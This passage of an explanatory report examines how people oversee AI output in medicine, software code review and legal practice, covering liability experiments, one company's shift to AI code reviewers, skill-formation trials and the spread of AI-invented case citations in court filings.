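The American ratings look like this when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
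| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor who gave the same dose, with the same bad result, was rated 0.42 points higher with the AI's support than without it. This difference was modest but at least as large as the difference between giving the standard dose and the unusual one. German physicians also judged the unusual dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no significant difference to German laypeople's judgments of that dose.

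Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a hypothetical radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

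Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third. A vendor's error figures can therefore matter in court as well as when a hospital chooses its software, and a doctor whose hospital never obtained them would lack a useful defence.

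How a hospital organises the work affects the verdict too. A later study by some of the same researchers, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, used the same brain scan and correct AI warning but varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. Among 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when they read the scan only after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when they read it both before and after. A second reading takes time, though, and someone else may decide whether the radiologist's schedule allows for it.

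These attitudes give doctors a reason to defer to the software. In the mammography experiment, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even when they faced no risk of a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-scan studies, said that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". A cautious radiologist may order another scan instead of overruling a false alarm, and the extra scan costs money and worries the patient. In the formula for catching errors, the legal risk lowers P(can act), because a doctor who recognises a false alarm may still decide it is safer to go along with it.

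The experiments are limited evidence about who gets the blame, because participants judged only the doctor. They weren't asked to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital that installed the system and the company that made it. Lawyers in a real case might try to bring in all three.

### Licences, contracts and disclosure

A doctor can also lose the right to practise. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which advises the American bodies that license and discipline doctors, recommended that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its advice and be ready to explain why they followed it or didn't. That rule is fair for a scribe, which a doctor can switch off, but it fits the sepsis alarm less well because the doctor did not choose it.

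Medical boards have no such power over vendors. Much of what a vendor owes a hospital depends on their contract. In 2009 the researchers Ross Koppel and David Kreda drew attention to "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for record systems, which moved liability for software faults from the vendor to its customers. Vendor contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how common such clauses are for AI today.

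Federal rules have regulated vendors mainly by requiring disclosure. From 2025, developers of federally certified record systems had to let users see standard information about the prediction tools they supplied, including what data a tool was trained on and how it had performed in tests. A developer with no results from outside testing could say so. These rules would have helped a hospital considering the sepsis model in 2018, but they would not have required anyone to run the test that Michigan ran. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

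### Blame in one place and repairs in another

The sepsis model clearly shows the diffusion of accountability that Sánchez sees in AI decision support generally. Epic tested the model against its own definition of sepsis, hospitals often installed it without testing it themselves, and clinicians worked with the alerts they received. A doctor might be held responsible for missing sepsis in a patient the model didn't flag, but it is much less clear who should be held responsible for a model that missed two cases in three.

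Responsibility for an AI scribe's notes falls mainly on the clinician who signs them. The Dutch cardiologists wrote that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". This is only partly a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for a person who takes the blame with little control, because the clinician heard the conversation, can rewrite any line and can decline to use the software. But the clinician does not control what causes the errors. Correcting a wrong dose in one note does not stop the scribe from making the same mistake in a colleague's clinic that afternoon, and whoever sets the appointment schedule largely decides how much time clinicians have to look for such mistakes.

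Clinicians therefore seem to face more legal liability and professional discipline than their power to fix the fault would justify, though the evidence on liability comes from hypothetical cases. Vendors can repair a model. Hospitals can test it on their own patients, change the threshold or turn it off. Doctors can report a problem and protect the patient in front of them. Those at Michigan were fortunate that their university had researchers who could examine the records.

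Some hospitals are starting to do more of the checking. Davis built its error survey with an internal AI oversight committee before wider use of the scribe, and the survey took physicians a median of 38 seconds to complete. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, which could be an early sign that they have stopped reading closely. A hospital could measure how many errors physicians miss by using the simulated visits that Raka and colleagues propose for trainees. Experienced doctors would see an actor playing a patient, receive a draft note with several planted errors, and correct it in the time their clinic normally allows.

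## Software developers who review code written by AI

A software developer who approves careless AI-written code usually has no licence to lose, whereas a doctor who signs a careless AI-drafted note can lose theirs. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) contrasts software with medicine, where regulators demand supervised practice and professional associations have the means to uphold standards. Developers have expertise, but in most fields anyone may write software, so employers can change who writes it and who checks it as quickly as they want.

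### From writing code to approving it

Developers customarily check each other's work. A developer submits a change to a program as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it before it becomes part of the shared code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this custom to formal inspections, which had meetings and assigned roles. Most teams now use a lighter version, in which a few colleagues comment when they have time. Projects where more people take part in review tend to have fewer defects after release. Developers also learn from review, because it makes them read code they didn't write.

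AI agents now write much of the code that developers submit. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These companies build the models, so they probably use AI for more of their code than most employers do. Some of their staff now read little of the code. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," wrote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI.

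Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they use AI, they step through running code less often and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before.

### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

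AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all the developers at once in early 2026, and better models or something else could have caused it. The rise was largest among managers, who went back to writing code without anyone first having to negotiate with a profession. Their output rose by about 86% when they adopted AI.

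The extra code then needed reviewers. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
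| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human effort increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. For these unreviewed pull requests, the first factor in the formula for catching errors, the chance that a human reviewer looks, was zero.

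When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the record does not show whether they read it carefully and found nothing wrong or did not read it at all. Some evidence suggests that reviewers did not simply approve AI's work unread. Pull requests written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

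Reviewers may also look for different things depending on who they think wrote the code. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria when code was labeled as AI-written. One test manager trusted such code more than a person's and gave it little attention when short of time. Participants who trusted AI less expected more logic errors in its code.

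### What a revert can reveal

The share of the company's pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo a faulty earlier change, fell slightly. If weaker review had let many more serious faults through, developers should have had more to undo. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it counts in favour of the company's decision to automate so much of the checking.

Revert rates are weak evidence about faults that cause no immediate trouble. Before a change is reverted, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A developer whose change crashes a website will probably have to revert it within the hour. A security hole or a small billing error can go unnoticed for years, and by then other code may depend on the faulty part, so developers will write a fix instead.

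He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI users were opening 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in the new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This suggests that the new code was not the source of the extra fixes, but the evidence is rough because the researchers couldn't see which files each fix touched.

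A company could learn more by tracing each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then comparing bug rates among changes that a person had commented on, approved without comment or never seen. It would have to compare changes of similar difficulty, since people presumably spend more time on risky ones.

### How well AI reviews code

Yang and colleagues traced bugs back in this way to test AI reviewers. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, and had AI agents review them without telling the agents about the bugs. The best agent named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, and models released since July 2026 may well do better.

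Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the best agent found 79.6% of those. It also found 64.2% of the other half, which human reviewers had missed. A team that added this agent to its human reviewers could therefore expect to catch many bugs that people miss. The comparison cannot include bugs that neither people nor machines have found.

The agents scored up to 25.5% lower on private code from a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They mostly read code and seldom ran it, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description of what a change did.

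This test counted the bugs that agents caught but not their false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 current models judged pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Developers who get many false alarms may start to ignore the AI reviewer, as some endoscopists seem to do with a polyp detector.

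*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Over 95% of the AI comments were about improving code or finding defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and shared knowledge. A team that hands all its reviewing to AI could catch as many bugs as before but lose one of the ways its junior members learn.

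When one AI model writes code and another reviews it, both may make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. In a hypothetical case, two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs. About 8% of bugs get past both if their misses are unrelated, but about 17% do if the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed.

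Many human reviewers use AI themselves, so their reviews are not fully independent of it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which expert developers worked from AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

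Programmers stopped reading machine code long ago and may one day stop reading today's code too, but they have more reason to check an AI agent's work than a compiler's. A compiler follows exact rules to translate code into instructions for the processor. An AI agent works from a request in ordinary English and has to fill in whatever the request left out, so somebody still has to find out whether it filled the gaps as the customer wanted. Running the program will often show this, but it is less help with situations that nobody thought to test.

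### Learning a new library with and without AI

For now, therefore, people who understand code are still useful for checking it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether developers acquire that understanding while AI writes code for them. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious commercial reason to want an unfavourable result.

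The 52 participants had all used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

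The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into only one.

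Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
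| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The participants who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people who had no AI. Only the two who questioned the assistant about code it had already written clearly did better. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. Still, nothing in the table suggests that using AI must prevent learning.

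The study covered a single hour of work with one library, so its results may not hold over a career. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, received a flat fee and were told to work fast, so they had less reason to master Trio than someone who needed it for a job. The assistant was an older chat model that responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents, which need less input from the user, would reduce learning further, but they did not test this. During the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Either AI had become an ordinary part of coding for them or they cared very little about learning Trio.

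The trial tested never-skilling, not the skill erosion that some accountants described after their firm withdrew its software. Never-skilling can also affect experienced developers. Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and participants with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of experience. New libraries appear all the time, so even experienced developers could gradually end up approving code built on tools they never learned.

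Other trials have mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without it. But on a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%, and the gap was much the same 48 hours later.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes that found the opposite. Among 211 participants, access to AI raised scores on a later unassisted test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. In a larger set of trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants, AI harmed later unassisted performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions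 instead of hints. These comparisons also depend on how people chose to use AI, but they fit the pattern in the Anthropic trial. For a company that wants its juniors to learn, giving them time to ask why the code works probably matters more than whether they use AI.

### Who trains the experts

A company may have little reason to give them that time. Lovett argues that a profession's expertise is a shared stock, like a fishery. Firms hire experienced people whom other firms trained, and a firm that trains its own may lose them to a competitor. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, but shares the loss of a future expert with every other firm that might have hired that person.

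Suppose that training a junior developer costs a firm €50,000 more than giving the same work to AI. The junior later becomes an expert who brings employers €200,000 in extra profit, spread equally over 100 firms because people change jobs. A firm that trained the junior would get back only €2,000, so it doesn't train anyone, even though the firms together would gain €150,000 if it did.

Firms have always had this problem, but Lovett thinks their need for junior labour used to hide it. They hired beginners to do the simple work and produced experts as a by-product. AI removes that need. It can also weaken the training of beginners who do get hired, because they can produce good work without struggling through the problems that would have taught them to judge it. Employment figures would not show this weaker training.

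Firms that cut junior posts would not notice the effect soon, because the experts they can hire today started work five to 20 years ago. Lovett expects that if firms began cutting these posts in 2023, the shortage of experienced people will appear between 2030 and 2045.

The argument depends on how much of the benefit a firm can keep. In the example, a firm that kept more than a quarter of it would train juniors, and firms whose systems take years to learn may well do so. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out that some senior knowledge concerns a particular firm's clients and history, which no outsider can bring. Juniors could also accept lower pay while they learn, since they will earn more later. That works less well when AI does a beginner's tasks for almost nothing, because the fair wage for a trainee might be close to zero.

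Lovett presents the exhaustion of a whole profession's expertise as a prediction, "not an observed outcome", and says that the shared stock of expertise is still healthy in most professions. The argument depends on a gap between how well people perform with AI and what they can do alone. Lovett treats this gap as established wherever researchers have tested it, citing the Polish colonoscopy study, but the Norwegian trial found no clear loss in its endoscopists, and Contractor and Reyes found a gain. The prediction also assumes that AI will keep needing expert human oversight. If AI reviewers keep improving as they did in the first half of 2026, that could become the argument's weakest assumption, at least for software.

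### Entry-level jobs since 2022

The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for the first part of Lovett's mechanism, the disappearance of junior posts, in American payroll records covering several million workers a month. Lovett reports that in the occupations most exposed to AI, they found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. The declines were concentrated where AI mainly does the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

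Hosseini and Lichtinger studied data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. According to Brookings, firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopting firms mostly cut back on recruiting rather than laying people off.

AI is not the only possible cause. American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. A hiring freeze hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, and they found no similar age gap in less exposed occupations, so a general downturn is a poor explanation. A slump specific to junior technology jobs is harder to rule out. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in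 ways that affect whom they hire.

Lovett cites a broader, less alarming Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. But a fall in hiring among the youngest workers might not show up in averages over all workers, so the Danish and American results may both be right.

AI probably contributed to the American decline in junior employment, but nobody has shown how much. The decline also doesn't necessarily mean that expertise has fallen, because firms may have hired more beginners than they needed, and people who don't get a first job at 23 may get one at 26. To test Lovett's prediction, researchers would have to give the same unassisted tasks to successive generations of developers at the same career stage, and nobody appears to have done that.

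### Asking developers to explain their code

Bodkin and colleagues propose the *comprehension audit*, a check that AI companies could start now. Independent auditors would pick a piece of recent work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of those people would have to understand each important part, including how the code behaves and why the team designed it that way. If none of them could explain a part, work on it would stop until one of them could.

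This resembles a pilot's simulator check, except that developers don't have to pass it to keep their jobs. It would also test something slightly different from oversight capacity, since a developer who can explain a design may still miss a bug in it. Auditors could address this by planting a few errors. Finding someone to insist on the audits would be harder. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme for advanced AI that makes further development depend on such proof of understanding.

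He and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution: companies should decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A software company could adopt either idea without asking a regulator or a professional body, but it could just as easily drop the idea the first time a release was delayed as a result.

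## Lawyers, AI research tools and invented citations

Since 2023, lawyers in hundreds of cases have cited rulings that an AI system made up. They did this even though lawyers who file an argument in court know that an opponent will search it for mistakes, that a judge will read it, and that they could lose their licence. A software company, by contrast, can release faulty code that nobody outside the company will ever read.

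### Research tools that write answers

Lawyers in countries such as the United States and England argue partly from precedent, so they look for earlier rulings that support their client. They identify each ruling by a citation, which usually gives the names of the parties and the volume and page where it appears. For decades they found rulings by searching commercial databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, which returned documents for them to read.

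Generative AI returns a written answer with citations already in place. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can produce a plausible citation to a case that does not exist. Legal publishers try to prevent this with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the program searches a database and the language model writes from the documents found. The model can still misdescribe those documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found such tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin tracked vendors' marketing and found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked.

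AI has also entered software that lawyers may not think of as AI. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report saying that the reference is understood to have come from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Such search answers are infrastructural AI because a lawyer can rely on them without deciding to use an AI tool.

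An invented case is unusually easy to catch. Anyone who doubts a citation can type it into a database, sometimes a free one, and see within a minute or so whether the case exists. A disputed ECG, by contrast, needs a panel of experts. In the formula for catching errors, P(recognises it) is close to 1 for anyone who checks, and so is P(can act), because the lawyer can delete the citation. When an invented case reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked the citation. Such incidents are therefore good evidence of failing attention but weak evidence that lawyers have lost legal skill.

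### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had always worked in state courts, used ChatGPT to research a point of federal bankruptcy law that was new to him. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document because Schwartz could not practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but opened none of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

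Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and the judge could not find several of them either. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but still presented it to the court as real. He explained that he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up." The failed search was evidence that the case was fake, but he explained it away because he wrongly believed that ChatGPT could not invent cases.

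Reading the supposed ruling would also have shown that it was fake. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the case it describes changes from a claim over one man's death to a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. The lawyers made things worse by standing by the invented cases for weeks, and LoDuca lied about being on holiday to get more time. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which their firm was jointly responsible.

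The judge also attached the invented ruling to his opinion as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis copied it into their databases as if it were real, with links to other nonexistent cases. They removed the text within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited it, in a decision disciplining another lawyer.

### The High Court's warning in Ayinde

Two years later, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited non-existent cases and denied using AI. The judges said that if she had used it, her denial was untruthful. The law centre that had hired her said it did not normally check barristers' citations, according to passages quoted by Mountford Chambers. In the other case, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client. The court called this a "lamentable failure"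 and referred him to his regulator, according to BIICL, a legal research institute.

The judges thought the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but decided against bringing them. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they put more emphasis on heads of chambers and managing partners, who must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that their lawyers understand their duties. Future hearings may examine whether these leaders have done so. Edge (2025) adds that courts will seldom let offenders off with only a reprimand.

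The court compared relying on AI with relying on a trainee's work. The comparison is fair as a rule about responsibility but less useful as a guide to checking. A supervisor can ask a trainee where a case came from and learns over time which trainees are careless. Few trainees would invent a ruling, so supervisors had little reason to check for invented ones.

In all three cases, somebody trusted research that someone else had supplied. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, the law centre trusted its barrister, and the solicitor trusted his client. Lawyers evidently relied on each other this way before AI, and the habit probably saved a lot of time while the people doing the research were reading real cases.

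### Counting the known cases

Charlotin keeps the most widely cited list, the AI Hallucination Cases database, which covers court decisions around the world. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

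The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models, and says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Some of this fall may disappear as more decisions come to light. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the November total leaves about 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin has apparently kept finding older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

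The list is also a poor guide to how often AI misleads lawyers. It includes only cases in which a judge discussed the problem, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that an opponent noticed but the judge ignored. It also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged, a problem other trackers share. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using AI to write that section. The court did not decide where they came from, but another tracker listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026).

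Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If that number tripled while the number of known cases of invented citations doubled, lawyers would be making fewer such errors per AI-assisted filing, even though the rising count would make the problem look worse.

### Who gets caught

Most offenders are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee classifies 64% of his entries as self-represented parties, 18% as lawyers and the rest as mixed or unclear. People without legal training lack the expertise to oversee the system, so their mistakes provide little evidence about professional oversight.

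Lawyers who submit invented citations tend to work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found 129 firms and offices involved. Half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers: K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

Small practices are common in the United States, so they would make up much of any such list. But they also have fewer people to read a draft before it goes out, and Pfefferkorn describes lawyers struggling with heavy caseloads, illness and unreliable colleagues. Large firms may make fewer of these mistakes or catch more of them before a judge writes about them.

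Buying specialist software does not remove the risk of invented citations. Vaquill found that 117 of the American lawyer cases named a tool, with about 57 mentioning ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 naming a product sold to lawyers. In January 2026 a federal judge fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier" research tools, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026).

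### Whoever signs answers for it

The profession has kept its old rule that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it. The American Bar Association (ABA) applied this rule to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers may use AI but should understand its limits and check its output. How much they need to check depends "on the GAI tool and the specific task". Managers must set clear policies on what their firms allow. The opinion is advisory, since state authorities discipline lawyers under their own rules.

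Courts have since added duties of their own. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. The Nebraska judges said that the duty to verify is the same with or without AI, which means a court need not find out how an error arose. Some judges now criticise lawyers for failing to spot an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026).

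Holding lawyers responsible for the briefs they sign avoids much of the blurred accountability that surrounds AI in hospital records, where a doctor may be liable for a warning system that managers chose. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief before signing it, so the person blamed for a mistake could have prevented it. This is less true of a lawyer who signs at the last moment. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief late but still accepted responsibility for it.

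### What the penalties have achieved

The largest penalty for an American lawyer in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $30,000 fine in early 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. In New York, a judge ended a case as a sanction and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the people who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

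Most penalties are much smaller. In the American cases where a lawyer had to pay, the median was $3,000, and only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, although the brief contained what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of bad citations.

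Early penalties and warnings did not stop lawyers from citing invented cases. Vaquill counts four American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. An Alabama lawyer who had been personally warned promised not to repeat the mistake, then did so (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). In New York, a lawyer with 23 fake citations in his appeal papers told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*).

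The heavier penalties of early 2026 may have contributed to the fall since then, but better models are at least as likely a cause. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help to separate the two effects, because better models should reduce errors in both groups, while fines and suspensions should mainly affect lawyers. The quarterly totals combine the groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

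Penalties may do more to encourage honesty once a fake citation is discovered. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly.

### Checking a citation and checking an argument

Confirming that a case exists takes almost no legal expertise. A clerk can do it, and so can software such as the automated checker Charlotin has built. Finding a quotation in a ruling is nearly as easy. But a real ruling may not support the claim it is cited for. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation will pass a database search, and a quick skim may suggest that it is relevant. To catch the error, somebody has to read the ruling, separate what the court decided from what it said in passing, and compare the facts with those of the client's case.

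After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, one lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. The lawyers in the Oregon case similarly deleted invented rulings but kept the statements of law those rulings were supposed to support, which the judge called a cover-up.

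Omissions are the hardest errors to check for. An AI tool may cite ten real cases and describe them accurately, but leave out an eleventh that would defeat the argument. Nothing in the draft shows that a case is missing, just as nothing on the screen marks a polyp that the software has missed. A lawyer can notice the omission only by knowing the field or doing independent research.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check whether a cited case exists, which is a safeguard that doctors lack. That safeguard weakens if both sides use tools with similar blind spots. Judges are not a guaranteed safeguard either. Charlotin's database includes a May 2026 Georgia case involving a prosecutor and a judge, in which the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order. It also includes a Quebec arbitrator's award, which a court annulled because the award relied on authorities that did not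 exist.

Errors seem to be shifting towards kinds that are harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law. Above the Law describes a brief in which the AI attributed a word from one case to another case that cited it, an error that everyone involved could overlook.

Invented cases also expose lawyers who have not read the research. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs without checking them. If the AI invents a case in ten of the briefs, up to ten lawyers may have to answer to a judge. If a better model invents a case in only one, the other 99 lawyers will escape notice, even though they still aren't checking. The fall in fake citations is good for courts and clients, but it is not evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

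### Experiments with AI assistance

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises three trials of people doing legal work with AI. GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting, with little or no change in quality. Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Four software lawyers saved substantial time with a specialised model, but that study did not measure changes in accuracy.

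The 2026 paper's own randomised trial had a more favourable result. Participants reviewed requests for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors can win when the debtor never responds. With no opponent to find mistakes, the court's review matters more than usual. The AI highlighted passages and cited the documents it relied on, and participants who used it were faster and more accurate. This suggests AI can strengthen checking when its output leads the reviewer back to the evidence.

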